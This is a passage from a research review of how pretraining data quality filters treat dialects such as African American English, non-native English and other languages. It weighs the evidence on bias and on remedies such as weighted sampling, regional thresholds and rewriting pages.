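| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The banned-word filter and the toxicity classifier removed women more often than men. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of that gap comes from removing pornography. The quality filters removed men more often. Origin had no consistent effect, since the Wikipedia filter removed post-colonial men more often than Western men and the other quality filter removed them less often.

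These figures describe the people mentioned on the pages, not the pages' authors. A London newspaper's report on a Nigerian minister counts as a mention of a post-colonial politician, whatever English the reporter uses. The study is useful evidence about whose mentions filtering removes from a corpus, but it cannot measure bias against how anyone writes.

It also shows that quality filters are a poor way to reduce harm. The Wikipedia filter kept more than 90% of the sentences the other filters flagged as harmful, and the Reddit filter kept about 69%.

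### African American English under 16 filters

African American English is rare in pretraining corpora even where developers use no list of banned words. Deas and colleagues ran the tweet-trained classifier on 12 open corpora. It labeled 0.18% of documents as African American English in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.007% in an earlier version of RedPajama. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which contains educational pages selected from FineWeb. Selecting for educational value therefore seems to have cut the share about thirtyfold, although the FineWeb figure comes from a sample.

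Much of the African American English that remains is not authentic. The three native speakers read C4 texts that contained features of the dialect and judged that 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those did not appear to have a human author, and others included posts from companies imitating the dialect to sell products. About 12% of the documents that the classifier had labelled shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of African American culture but do not represent ordinary conversation well.

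The readers also considered some texts offensive or stereotyped, but they disagreed so much about which ones that the percentages mean little.

The team took 235,490 RedPajama-v2 documents that the classifier had labelled African American English with at least 80% confidence, and the same number labelled White-aligned. They scored both sets with 16 filters, including language classifiers, toxicity detectors and the quality classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The African American English set had a lower average score on 13 of the 16, including the language and toxicity filters.

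Two of the three filters that favoured the African American set had learned to recognise text resembling Wikipedia. Deas and colleagues noted this but did not explain it. Subject matter may be the reason. In the study by Lucy and colleagues, a Wikipedia classifier kept 21% of pages from music sites, compared with a tenth of pages overall. If many of the labelled documents are about rappers, a preference for text about musicians could outweigh any penalty for dialect.

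There are three reasons for caution about the result for the other 13 filters:

- The labels may be mostly wrong. In C4, the native speakers found features of African American English in only about 30% of documents that the classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "African American" set was not in the dialect.
- The African American documents were about a third shorter on average, and many filters give shorter pages lower scores.
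- The researchers compared average scores, not removal rates, so the count of 13 doesn't show how much text a developer using these filters would lose.

### Form, topic or type of page?

A second test by Deas and colleagues shows how much the source of a text matters. They scored African American English from three sources: 11,787 passages from transcribed conversations, 10,000 song lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The three sets differed greatly in length, but all represented roughly the same variety, so dialect alone cannot explain the differences in score. The higher scores for conversation do little to help speakers of the dialect, because the web contains few transcripts and many lyrics.

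The studies differ in which cause of removal they can isolate:

| Cause | Closest test | What stayed constant |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Gururangan and colleagues on TOEFL essays | The exam and the kind of writer |
| Type of page or source | Deas and colleagues on conversations, lyrics and tweets | The variety of English, roughly |
| Form of language | None of the five studies | – |

The other experiments do not separate the causes. Comparing C4 with and without its banned-word filter isolates that filter's effect, but a banned word can reflect a page's subject as well as its writer's dialect. The regressions on websites control for topic and length, but the remaining penalty for Asia combines the effects of place names, other languages and possibly grammar.

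A direct test of form would compare the scores of two versions of the same page, such as one in Indian English and one in British English, with the same facts, names and layout. The closest result in these studies is a small penalty for first- and second-person pronouns in school newspapers, but native and non-native writers share that personal style.

None of the five studies compares learners with native writers on the same task. The claim that pretraining filters disadvantage non-native writers is therefore inferred from evidence about regions and dialects, which are not close substitutes for a writer's first language.

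Suitable texts for a better test already exist. The ICNALE essays that Li and Wan used would keep topic and text type constant, but few of the writers in their sample were native speakers. The American school essays that Stowe and colleagues used would allow a much larger comparison.

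## How do filters treat text in languages other than English?

Developers usually judge web pages in other languages by quality standards first developed for English. They apply these standards using machine translation or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings have similar numbers, whatever their language. Before that, a filter has to identify the page's language, and it makes many more mistakes with small languages than with large ones.

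### Recognising the language

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language classifiers on 373,230 lines of web text that native speakers had labelled, covering 109 languages. GlotLID, the classifier with the widest coverage, had an average F1 score of 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences but only 68.6% on the web text, counting only the languages it covers. CLD2 did best on the web text, with 79.3%, but it covers just 68 of the 109 languages. The team used existing classifiers to find the text, so the sample leaves out anything those classifiers fail to recognise, and the true error rates may be higher.

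Seven of the classifiers have 76 languages in common. On those languages, the average false positive rate, meaning the share of other languages' text that a classifier assigns to a given language, ranged from 0.1% to 1.4%. Even rates this low can fill a small language's corpus with text in other languages. Suppose a crawl contains 1 million pages in a small language and 1 billion in a large, closely related one. A classifier that recognises 95% of the small language's pages and mistakes 1% of the large language's pages for them will collect 950,000 correct pages and 10 million wrong ones.

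*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, reports that pages wrongly assigned to a small language sometimes made up more than 90% of its text. To measure this contamination, the developers counted the pages that contained none of the words typical of the language. These pages made up more than 10% of the total in about a third of the languages. The developers removed them unless the web address indicated the language. They made this exception because the word lists were too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins.

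In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the remaining documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Many languages have little other text online, but the classifier may add to the imbalance because the Bible was often the only clean text available to train it.

Dialects and mixed-language text don't fit a system that gives each text one label. Annotators gave two different labels to 2,043 lines in the *CommonLID* data, and for 1,218 of those lines both labels were kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. Lines that mixed languages without a dominant one stayed in the test with several labels each, so a classifier that gives one answer per line cannot match every label.

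Filters meant to remove English can also remove text in other languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a classifier to remove stray English lines, but they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Southern Sotho and Shona because it mistook too many of their lines for English. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, but Shona, a Bantu language spoken mainly in Zimbabwe, does not.

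### Translating rated pages out of English

A method called JQL, which Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, carries human ratings of English pages into 35 European languages:

1. Fifteen people rated 511 English pages for educational value, following FineWeb-Edu's prompt. Each page received three ratings.
2. The team machine-translated the pages into the 35 languages and kept the human ratings.
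3. Several language models rated the translations. The team chose three whose rankings closely matched the human ones: versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama.
4. These three models rated up to 500,000 real web pages in each language.
5. Small scoring models learned to predict those ratings from embeddings of the pages.

JQL kept a page only if scoring models based on Gemma, Mistral and Llama all placed it above a chosen percentile. The team trained small models in 13 languages to compare JQL with FineWeb2's rules. With the cut-off at the 60th percentile, JQL kept 4.8% more text than FineWeb2's rules, and final benchmark results were 4.6% better. At the 70th, it kept 15.8% less text, and results were 7.2% better. These gains are relative increases in the probability that a model gave to correct answers.

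JQL's scoring models also matched human rankings about as well on translated test pages in Arabic, Thai and Mandarin Chinese as on those in the European languages, although they were not trained on any of these three languages. They did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model was trained on little text in those languages.

People rated only the English versions of the test pages. Ali and colleagues say they translated these pages because rating pages by hand in every language was not feasible. The ratings show that JQL ranks a Bulgarian translation much as people ranked the English original, but they don't show whether it would rank a Bulgarian village's website as Bulgarians would.

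### Translating web pages into English

A more recent method translates in the opposite direction, into English. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate a random 0.1% of the pages in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages, producing about 5 million translations. They told the model to preserve each page's style and even its mistakes, because they wanted the training data to reflect what people write in those languages.

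The English FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers then scored the translations. The team trained a small model to predict each score from an embedding of the original page, and added about a million English pages to the training data. The resulting filter scores the remaining pages without translating them, and the team kept the top 10% in each language.

The table gives average benchmark scores for models trained on the selected text. The comparison classifier learned from examples of good text in many languages instead of from English scores.

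| Model size (parameters) | Rules only | Classifier trained on multilingual examples | Adapted FineWeb-Edu | Adapted DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 38.5% | 41.2% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion | 44.0% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| 8 billion | 52.9% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

The adapted English classifiers therefore did about as well as the multilingual one. The gains were smaller in the larger models, partly because those models were trained on the filtered text only in a final stage.

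The filter also gave machine-written encyclopaedia articles higher scores than ordinary web pages in languages left out of its training, even Basque, which has no known relatives. Scores in the left-out languages were lower overall, so a single cut-off for all languages would remove more of their text. Selecting the top 10% within each language avoids this. For languages beyond the largest 100, the team compared the filter's scores with ratings by three language models and found a positive correlation in all but two cases. Both tests use a language model's output as the standard of quality, so they are weak evidence about what speakers of those languages would value.

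### Separate classifiers for each language

*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) describes a corpus called FineWeb2-HQ, built by training a separate classifier for each of 20 languages to find "structured" and "knowledge-rich" text. The positive training examples included exam questions and conversations with AI assistants, and the negative examples were random web pages. A model trained on the selected text matched the baseline on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with as little as 15% of the training tokens.

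Using a separate classifier for each language does not guarantee that it will judge text by local standards. The training examples included MMLU questions that professionals had translated from English, and one version of the training data drew on a large collection of AI-generated samples.

The language of a classifier's training examples may matter less than their format. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used a classifier trained only on Nordic languages to select French pages. A model trained on those pages averaged 41.5% on French benchmarks, against 40.9% with a classifier trained on French. The difference is too small to favour either classifier, since changing the random sample of training examples could shift the French result by 0.8 points. The classifiers may have learned features of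 good writing that French and Swedish share, or they may have learned to recognise Wikipedia's formatting and the templates of chatbot training data.

Filters trained on translated examples do not always perform best. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that, for French text, an embedding-based filter beat a classifier trained on translated DCLM examples. A corpus of translated educational text did even better, but the researchers expected this because the benchmarks were also translated.

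Turki and colleagues also trained classifiers to reject fluent text that they considered of little use. One example is a page of news from French schools, which reports that pupils were collecting newspapers and that 118 children had enrolled at the nursery school. Few encyclopaedias would record these details. The researchers call the page "hyper-local, administrative, and transient" and a perfect example of what a filter should learn to reject.

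### Pipelines built locally

Developers who build a corpus for their own language still borrow heavily from methods designed for English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya et al., 2025) describes an Arabic pipeline that removes repetitive, badly extracted and list-like pages with rules adapted from FineWeb. The team then had a language model rate 100,000 Arabic pages for educational value, using FineWeb-Edu's prompt. In a trial on 10,000 pages, the model gave lower ratings when the prompt was translated into Arabic, and the team chose the English version because the model followed it better.

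The educational filter raised the average score on ten Arabic benchmarks from 34.0% to 34.7%. In a later comparison, repeated runs on the final corpus varied by about 0.35 points, so the gain is modest.

The Indian project BharatGen built PARAM-1, a model for Hindi and English. According to *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025), the Hindi text came from scanned books, government-funded translations and cleaned web collections. The pipeline kept only documents in the highest of three quality bands and discarded code and mathematics. It also separated Hindi from English to avoid "code mixing", the use of two languages in the same text. The team describes this as widespread in India, so the separation probably removed some ordinary Indian writing.

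Other local filters target particular kinds of junk. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, describes a classifier meant to catch gambling pages, advertising and text written to rank high in search results, all of which can be grammatically correct. The classifier's developers abandoned an early version because it also discarded legitimate short texts.

Training a filter in the local language can change which subjects it keeps. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that text about food and dining made up a similar share of Romanian and English web text before filtering. A Romanian classifier increased that share in the Romanian text, while an English classifier reduced it in the English text. Because the two classifiers were applied to different pages, the Romanian food pages may have been more informative. The Romanian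 filter also produced better benchmark results than JQL.

*FineWeb2* describes an automatic method that adjusts filtering rules to each language. The resulting corpus beat earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, but corpora that specialists had built for a single language sometimes did better.

### What gets lost

Filtering can remove most of the text in a language, for instance when a classifier fails to recognise it. It can also keep plenty of text in a major language but lose what people in one region write. For example, a Spanish corpus might contain billions of pages but hardly any from Guatemala.

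The closest test of local knowledge before and after filtering uses INCLUDE, a set of questions from academic and professional exams in 44 languages, many of them about regional matters. Turki and colleagues trained small models on FineWeb2 text with and without a quality classifier. The models answered these shares of the questions correctly:

| Language | FineWeb2's rules only | Classifier for that language | Multilingual classifier |
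|---|---|---|---|
| French | 38.7% | 41.5% | 42.2% |
| Spanish | 34.9% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Arabic | 30.3% | 26.8% | 30.4% |

Quality filtering usually raised the score, but the Arabic classifier lowered it. Chance could explain much of the difference, since the drop amounts to 19 fewer correct answers on about 550 questions, and a second classifier trained on a different sample of examples reduced the drop to ten.

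A filter's strictness may matter more. When the team kept 15% of French pages instead of 10%, the INCLUDE score rose from 42.2% to 47.3%, which suggests the stricter cut-off had removed useful regional knowledge. In Arabic, keeping only the top 10% and repeating it ten times gave a lower average across all benchmarks than keeping 56%. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite in German, where repeated training on a small, strictly filtered corpus beat a single pass over a larger one. German has far more online text than most languages, so that result may not hold for languages with less.

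Arabic also gave mixed results in the tests by AlOtaibi and colleagues. The score on one set of Arabic exam questions fell from 31.6% with the raw crawl to 28.1% with the cleaned, deduplicated corpus, while the score on a test of culturally specific knowledge rose from 32.2% to 33.0%. The educational filter then raised both scores.

These scores cannot show whether a corpus still contains local news, dialect or everyday conversation, because exams rarely cover these. A model may also score higher because it has become better at answering questions in general, even if it has learned less about a region. INCLUDE has another weakness as a test of these filters, because both the single-language and the multilingual classifiers were trained on its questions as examples of good text. The adapted English classifiers were not, yet models trained on the text they selected also scored slightly higher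 on INCLUDE than models trained on text filtered only by rules.

Sabolčec and colleagues also used CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge by country. The adapted FineWeb-Edu filter averaged 61.6% and the multilingual classifier 61.4%, while a version trained only on English embeddings averaged 59.3%. They conclude that adapting the classifier does not in itself introduce cultural bias. However, they did not test a model given unfiltered text in the same final stage, so we can't tell from these results how quality filtering itself affects scores. The results for single countries are also unreliable because they can depend on very few answers. For example, the French scores of 64.3% and 57.1% appear to be nine and eight correct answers out of 14.

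Few studies compare a filter's decisions with those of people reading the original language. AlOtaibi and colleagues had annotators label 100 Arabic pages as high or low quality. On a balanced set of 52, the best of three fastText classifiers agreed with the annotators 90% of the time and the worst 54%, which is close to chance. The difference came from the classifiers' training texts. The comparison did not include the educational classifier, which the team preferred for its final corpus.

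The audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that people would have kept 88.5% of the content that pretraining filters flagged. Filters and chatbot guardrails also flagged mentions of Central Americans disproportionately often. This suggests that filters can remove regional content from the text in a major language, although a page that mentions Central Americans may come from anywhere.

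For image data, *FineVision* (2025) cites research in which keeping only images with English captions weakened a model's cultural understanding while raising its scores on Western-centred benchmarks. Filtering can therefore improve results on the usual benchmarks while removing material from other cultures.

A local pipeline cannot restore regional text that an earlier filter removed. PARAM-1's developers took most of their 3.48 trillion English tokens from existing collections, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. If filters had already removed pages in Indian English from those collections, the data taken from them would lack those pages too, even though the model was built in India.

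## Is filtering for quality justified, and can it be made fairer?

By removing the spam, menus and copies that fill a crawl, developers get a better model for the same compute.

Penedo and colleagues measured the gain by training identical models on different data. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. An identical model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% and 57%. FineWeb is itself filtered, so the difference comes only from selecting educational text. The FineWeb-Edu model also reached about 34% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best corpus on that test, needed 300 billion.

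Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind DCLM, compared quality classifiers that had learned from different reference corpora. Each classifier kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, and each resulting model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens. The score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers:

| Reference corpus | Score |
|---|---|
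| Chatbot training examples and simple explanations from Reddit (DCLM's choice) | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (GPT-3's method) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Reddit links | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, which uses rules but no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. Selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia or popular Reddit links therefore seems not to have helped, although the team could not fully explore how much scores vary between runs. Critics who object to those two reference corpora on moral grounds can use this result as a practical argument too.

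DCLM's recipe produced a model that scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. It beat the previous best model with public training data by 6.6 points and used 40% less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute as DCLM's model.

These models are small by the standards of 2026, but newer work in other languages also supports filtering. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* reports that, in French and English tests, accuracy was 6% higher with the highest-rated data than with the lowest-rated. In *Repetition over Diversity*, German models kept improving when trained repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered corpus, with no early sign of levelling off.

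### How much filtering is enough?

Early experiments showed that filtering can worsen some results. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4 and of the Pile, a corpus drawn from many kinds of sources. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 raised question-answering results by 2.5% on average. Removing 54% raised them by 0.7%, but results on questions about books fell by 6.7%.

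The quality score was a poor predictor of which subjects would benefit from filtering. Academic and biomedical texts scored low, yet results on questions in those two fields improved by about 6% with the lightest filter. By contrast, removing 39% of C4 to filter out toxic text lowered question-answering results by 2.7%. Heavy toxicity filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, though less likely to produce it. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a variety of sources mattered more than quality or size.

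DCLM later filtered much more strictly, and its models' benchmark scores rose. Mohri and colleagues then tested training without a filter. They separately applied five standard filters to a random 670 million tokens from a crawl, then trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the data many times. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five.

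The researchers measured how well each model predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a machine-written corpus, so training on unfiltered data gave better results even on the kind of text that filters favour. Large models also benefited from extra web pages with their words shuffled. This may be because a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disrupting what it learns from good text.

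Mohri and colleagues project that training on an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules only at about $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the figure is rough. If the pattern holds, the case for filtering is that it saves compute, and that case weakens as compute grows. The experiments did not test dialects, so they do not show who would benefit most from keeping the text that filters now remove.

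### The argument about language ideology

Gururangan and colleagues object to treating quality filtering as neutral cleaning. They borrow the term "language ideology" from linguistics, where it means the beliefs, often unspoken, that people use to justify treating some ways of speaking or writing as better than others. The argument against filtering has three premises:

1. Choosing a reference corpus means judging whose language is good.
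2. That judgement favours people who are richer, better educated and from the dominant English-speaking countries.
3. Benchmarks make the same judgement, so better benchmark scores cannot justify the filter.

The first two follow Gururangan and colleagues closely. The third extends their point that exams and literary prizes have language ideologies of their own.

A developer can dispute the first premise by saying that the choice was purely practical. Li and colleagues did not need to believe that Reddit explanations are good English, because they tried several reference corpora and kept the one that scored best. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) supports this defence. It found that quality classifiers improve models mainly by removing bad text, not by making the corpus resemble the reference texts, and that training on the filtered pages sometimes worked better than training on the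 reference texts.

But a filter can favour one form of language whatever its developer believes. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5. About 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) passed the threshold of 3 only after rewriting. In a further test, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

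This comes close to directly testing the effect of form, which the studies of regions and dialects don't do. However, it compares ordinary web prose with encyclopaedic prose rather than different varieties of English. The rewriting may also have made pages clearer and less cluttered, which a filter should reward.

The second premise holds only in a weaker form. The people who write the usual reference texts are unrepresentative. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures showing that 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male, and that racial minorities made up 17% of American newsroom staff in 2018 but 37% of the population. Yet the writers' backgrounds do not determine whose pages a filter removes. GPT-3's filter favoured school newspapers from richer and more urban areas, but Lucy and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia slightly favoured Asian websites over similar North American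 ones.

The third premise is partly right. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions in standard English, and FineWeb-Edu's prompt favours pages suitable for schools, so the filter predictably raises scores on school science. Benchmarks can also fail to measure harm to other groups. In the image study that *FineVision* cites, the English-only filter raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but worsened results for poorer groups.

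Still, benchmarks measure knowledge that is useful to speakers of any variety of English. A nurse in Lagos who asks about a drug dose needs an accurate answer, so a filter that improves the model's accuracy in pharmacology helps her too. But the benchmark cannot show whether the model can interpret the way she phrases her question.

### A direct test on African American English

Penedo and colleagues ran a test that bears on this question, though they say little about the result. They measured the perplexity of several kinds of text under their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models (lower is better):

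| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter that raised scores on school science also made the model much worse at predicting tweets. Perplexity rose by 95% for the White-aligned tweets and by 133% for the African American ones. Much of the increase for African American English therefore reflects worse prediction of informal writing in general.

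Most of the gap between the two sets of tweets also existed before the educational filter. Perplexity for the African American tweets was 2.5 times that of the other set under the FineWeb model and 3.0 times under the FineWeb-Edu model. Earlier filters may have caused some of the original gap, or the African American tweets may be harder to predict.

This is direct evidence that quality filtering can worsen a model's grasp of a dialect, but the test measured how well models predict tweets, not how well they answer questions written in the dialect. It also included no Indian English or learners' writing. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions whose grammar had been altered to match various dialects. Performance fell most for Singaporean English. That study did not compare filters, so it doesn't show whether filtering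 caused the drop.

Filtering is therefore well justified for a developer who wants a small model to pass exams. The same results also support Gururangan and colleagues' claim that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

### Can a model learn a variety from very little text?

Defenders of filtering can reply that a variety of English does not need a large share of the corpus, because a small share of trillions of tokens is still a lot of text. Deas and colleagues' classifier labelled 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents as African American English, which would be about 12 million tokens if those documents were of average length. Many of those labels are probably wrong, however, so the usable amount is likely to be much smaller.

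*DiaLLM* reports mixed results from training on a small, carefully collected sample. The researchers continued the pretraining of three open models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, roughly 1 million per variety. On a test of telling British, American and generic English apart, the score rose from 56.4% to 61.3% for a Qwen model and from 38.9% to 40.6% for a Llama model, but fell from 59.4% to 35.1% for a Gemma model. All three models' scores on GLUE, a general test of language understanding, fell by between 6 and 12 points, and later training recovered only part of the loss.

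Models needed more than exposure to a variety of English to write in it. The team trained models further on answers that a rule-based program had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. For the Llama model, people judged the resulting writing more dialectal than the writing produced after broader training. But the training method that optimized most strongly for an automatic score of dialect features did not produce the writing that people found most dialectal.

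Later training can also help models recognize dialects. In *DialectLLM* (2026), training on dialogues in several dialects raised a Qwen model's accuracy at identifying Indian English from 44.1% to 89.7%, with nine options to choose from.

The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on someone collecting authentic text and choosing to train on it. A model can learn the grammar of Indian English from a sample like this and still lack information about the villages, shops and disputes described on the pages that a filter removed.

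### Selecting by chance instead of by a cut-off

The cheapest remedy is to stop taking only the highest-scoring pages. *QuRating* describes a method that samples pages at random but favours high scores. The chance of choosing a document $d$ with score $s$ is proportional to

$$e^{s/\tau}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how much the score matters. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and a temperature of 2, a page that scores one standard deviation lower has about 61% of the other page's chance. At a temperature near 0, the method becomes a hard cut-off.

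The researchers selected 30 billion tokens from 260 billion in several ways and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. Random selection gave an average of 45.0% on ten tasks. The other results were:

| Score used | Hard cut-off | Sampling at a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 40.2% | 46.7% |
| Facts and trivia | 41.3% | 46.2% |
| Expertise required | 42.6% | 46.0% |
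| Writing style | 42.6% | 45.0% |

Sampling worked better than a cut-off for every quality score, and selecting for writing style was no better than choosing at random. A developer could therefore probably stop favoring polished prose with little loss in model performance, which should help English learners.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that stricter filtering worked better. Keeping the top 10% of pages under DCLM's classifier gave a score of 41.0, against 38.7 for the top 20%. They used a different classifier and a less heavily filtered starting corpus, and they compared cut-offs with each other, not with weighted sampling. The benefit of sampling may therefore depend on which quality score a developer uses.

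### Separate thresholds for topics and regions

In the study by Lucy and colleagues, the Wikipedia perplexity filter scored Asian pages about 0.15 standard deviations below similar North American ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that keeps 90% of the North American pages keeps 87% of the Asian ones, while one that keeps 10% of the North American pages keeps only 7.6% of the Asian ones, almost a quarter less.

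Giving each region its own threshold would remove that difference. It would also admit some Asian pages that score lower than rejected American ones, which is fair if the score underestimates the quality of those pages and wasteful otherwise. Regional thresholds are hard to apply in practice because they require knowing where each page comes from, which Al Ghussin and colleagues could determine for only about a quarter of their documents.

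Separate thresholds for each topic are easier, and Dolma 3 already uses them, but they don't help an Indian travel page that scores lower than a British one because of its English. A developer could also set a minimum share for each variety of English, but current dialect classifiers make so many mistakes that much of each share might be filled with text from other varieties.

### Judging content apart from form

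Another approach is to score a standardised copy of a page but train on the original. Sabolčec and colleagues did this across languages, using English translations to teach a small model how to score the untranslated pages. A developer could similarly have a large model rewrite a sample of pages in standard English and score the rewritten copies, then train a classifier to predict those scores from the originals. The large model would then have to process only the sample.

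Results across languages make this plausible for varieties of English, but the higher scores might not be deserved. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama model following FineWeb-Edu's prompt. If the model generally scores pages too high, the gains from rewriting may come as much from a weakness in the filter as from correcting unfairly low scores.

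### Replacing lists of banned words

FineWeb and DCLM apply their lists of banned words to web addresses, whereas C4 applies its list to the text of pages. Checking addresses takes almost no compute and doesn't remove a page just because its text contains a listed word. DCLM's developers accept that some harmful material will get through.

A toxicity classifier can use the whole text, but it takes more compute and may bring the bias back, as tests by Deas and colleagues suggest. A third option is to leave offensive text in the corpus and later train the model not to imitate it. Mohri and colleagues cite researchers who argue that toxic pretraining data makes this later training easier.

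### Adding text and opening the records

Developers can also add text from communities that are poorly represented on the web. *DiaLLM* used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for each variety. The corpus covers more than 25 regions, but *DiaLLM* could use only 18 of its collections because some custodians did not reply and other material was not in a usable form. Processing the text takes little compute, since 20 million tokens is about 0.0005% of DCLM's corpus, but collecting it with people's consent is expensive.

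The evidence on mixing sources is divided. Longpre and colleagues favoured varied sources, but when Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to DCLM's corpus, the average score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. Neither experiment tested adding text from underrepresented communities.

Publishing what filters remove lets outsiders check a corpus, though it does not change the corpus itself. RedPajama-v2, the collection that Deas and colleagues used, comes with scores from many filters. DCLM's developers released their whole starting pool, which takes up 370 terabytes even when compressed. Such releases can expose personal information, so developers need a way for people to have pages removed. As a less demanding minimum, Gururangan and colleagues suggest documenting why a filter prefers certain sources and running standard checks for bias before using it.

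### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

A developer can also have a language model rewrite weak pages in clean, encyclopaedic prose and train on the results. According to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, earlier projects did this only with pages that had already passed a filter. Their experiment suggests that rewriting could make some rejected pages usable too.

Suppose a guesthouse in Kerala asks visitors to "kindly prepone your arrival", Indian English for "bring forward", when a festival will close the road. A rewriting model might change this to "Please arrive earlier if a festival will close the road." A model trained on the new version could still advise a traveller, but it would learn nothing from it about how people in Kerala write English.

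Rewriting a document preserves local knowledge better than deleting it, as long as the rewrite adds no errors. But rewriting removes the writer's variety of English as completely as deletion does, and the loss is harder to notice. Counting place names would suggest that Kerala was well represented in the corpus, even if no sentence by anyone from Kerala remained.

The objection is weaker for some pages, such as product lists, which have little voice to lose. A learner who misspells every tenth word in a post about motorbike repair might also welcome the corrections. But a model told to fix errors may also change valid words such as "prepone". Learners' actual mistakes are worth keeping too, because a chatbot has to understand people who make them.

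Training on both versions would preserve the information and the voice. It would also use compute on the low-scoring text that the developer wanted to avoid, though this should matter less for larger models if Mohri and colleagues are right. As a compromise that uses less compute, the developer could rewrite most weak pages and keep a random sample of the originals.

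## Does data curation change whose values a model reflects?

Changing a language model's training text can change the opinions it expresses. It is unknown whether quality filters have this effect, because nobody seems to have trained models on differently filtered versions of the same web crawl and then surveyed their values.

### Writing, knowledge and values

A model can represent a group of people well or badly in three respects: how they write, what they know and what they value. For the guesthouse owner in Kerala, representing their writing means understanding "kindly prepone your arrival", and representing their knowledge means being able to tell a traveller which festival closes the road. Representing their values means answering whether grown children should live with their parents in a way the owner would find reasonable, or at least treating the owner's view fairly.

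A filter can remove a way of writing without removing the opinions of the people who write that way. Many Indians also write standard British English, and a newspaper column in that style may defend the same view as a forum post full of Indian idioms. Speakers of the same variety also disagree with each other.

Suppose 1,000 web pages discuss a policy. Of the 100 pages in a dialect, 60 support the policy, and of the 900 in standard English, 360 support it. Overall support is 42%. A filter that removes half the dialect pages lowers it to 41%, and one that removes them all lowers it to 40%. A model's average answer would barely change, but the stricter filter would leave it no pages in the dialect from which to learn what its speakers think.

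The effect is larger if a view appears mostly in one kind of text. If villagers argue against a dam mainly on a local forum, a filter that drops the forum for its spelling mistakes also removes most of their arguments.

A model can also contain information about a culture without reflecting its values. It may describe Nigerian churches accurately and in detail, yet answer moral questions as a secular American would. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) tested this by training a model on conversations in which people shared facts about a culture. The facts alone did not bring the model's answers to value questions closer to those of people in that culture.

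### Five steps from people to answers

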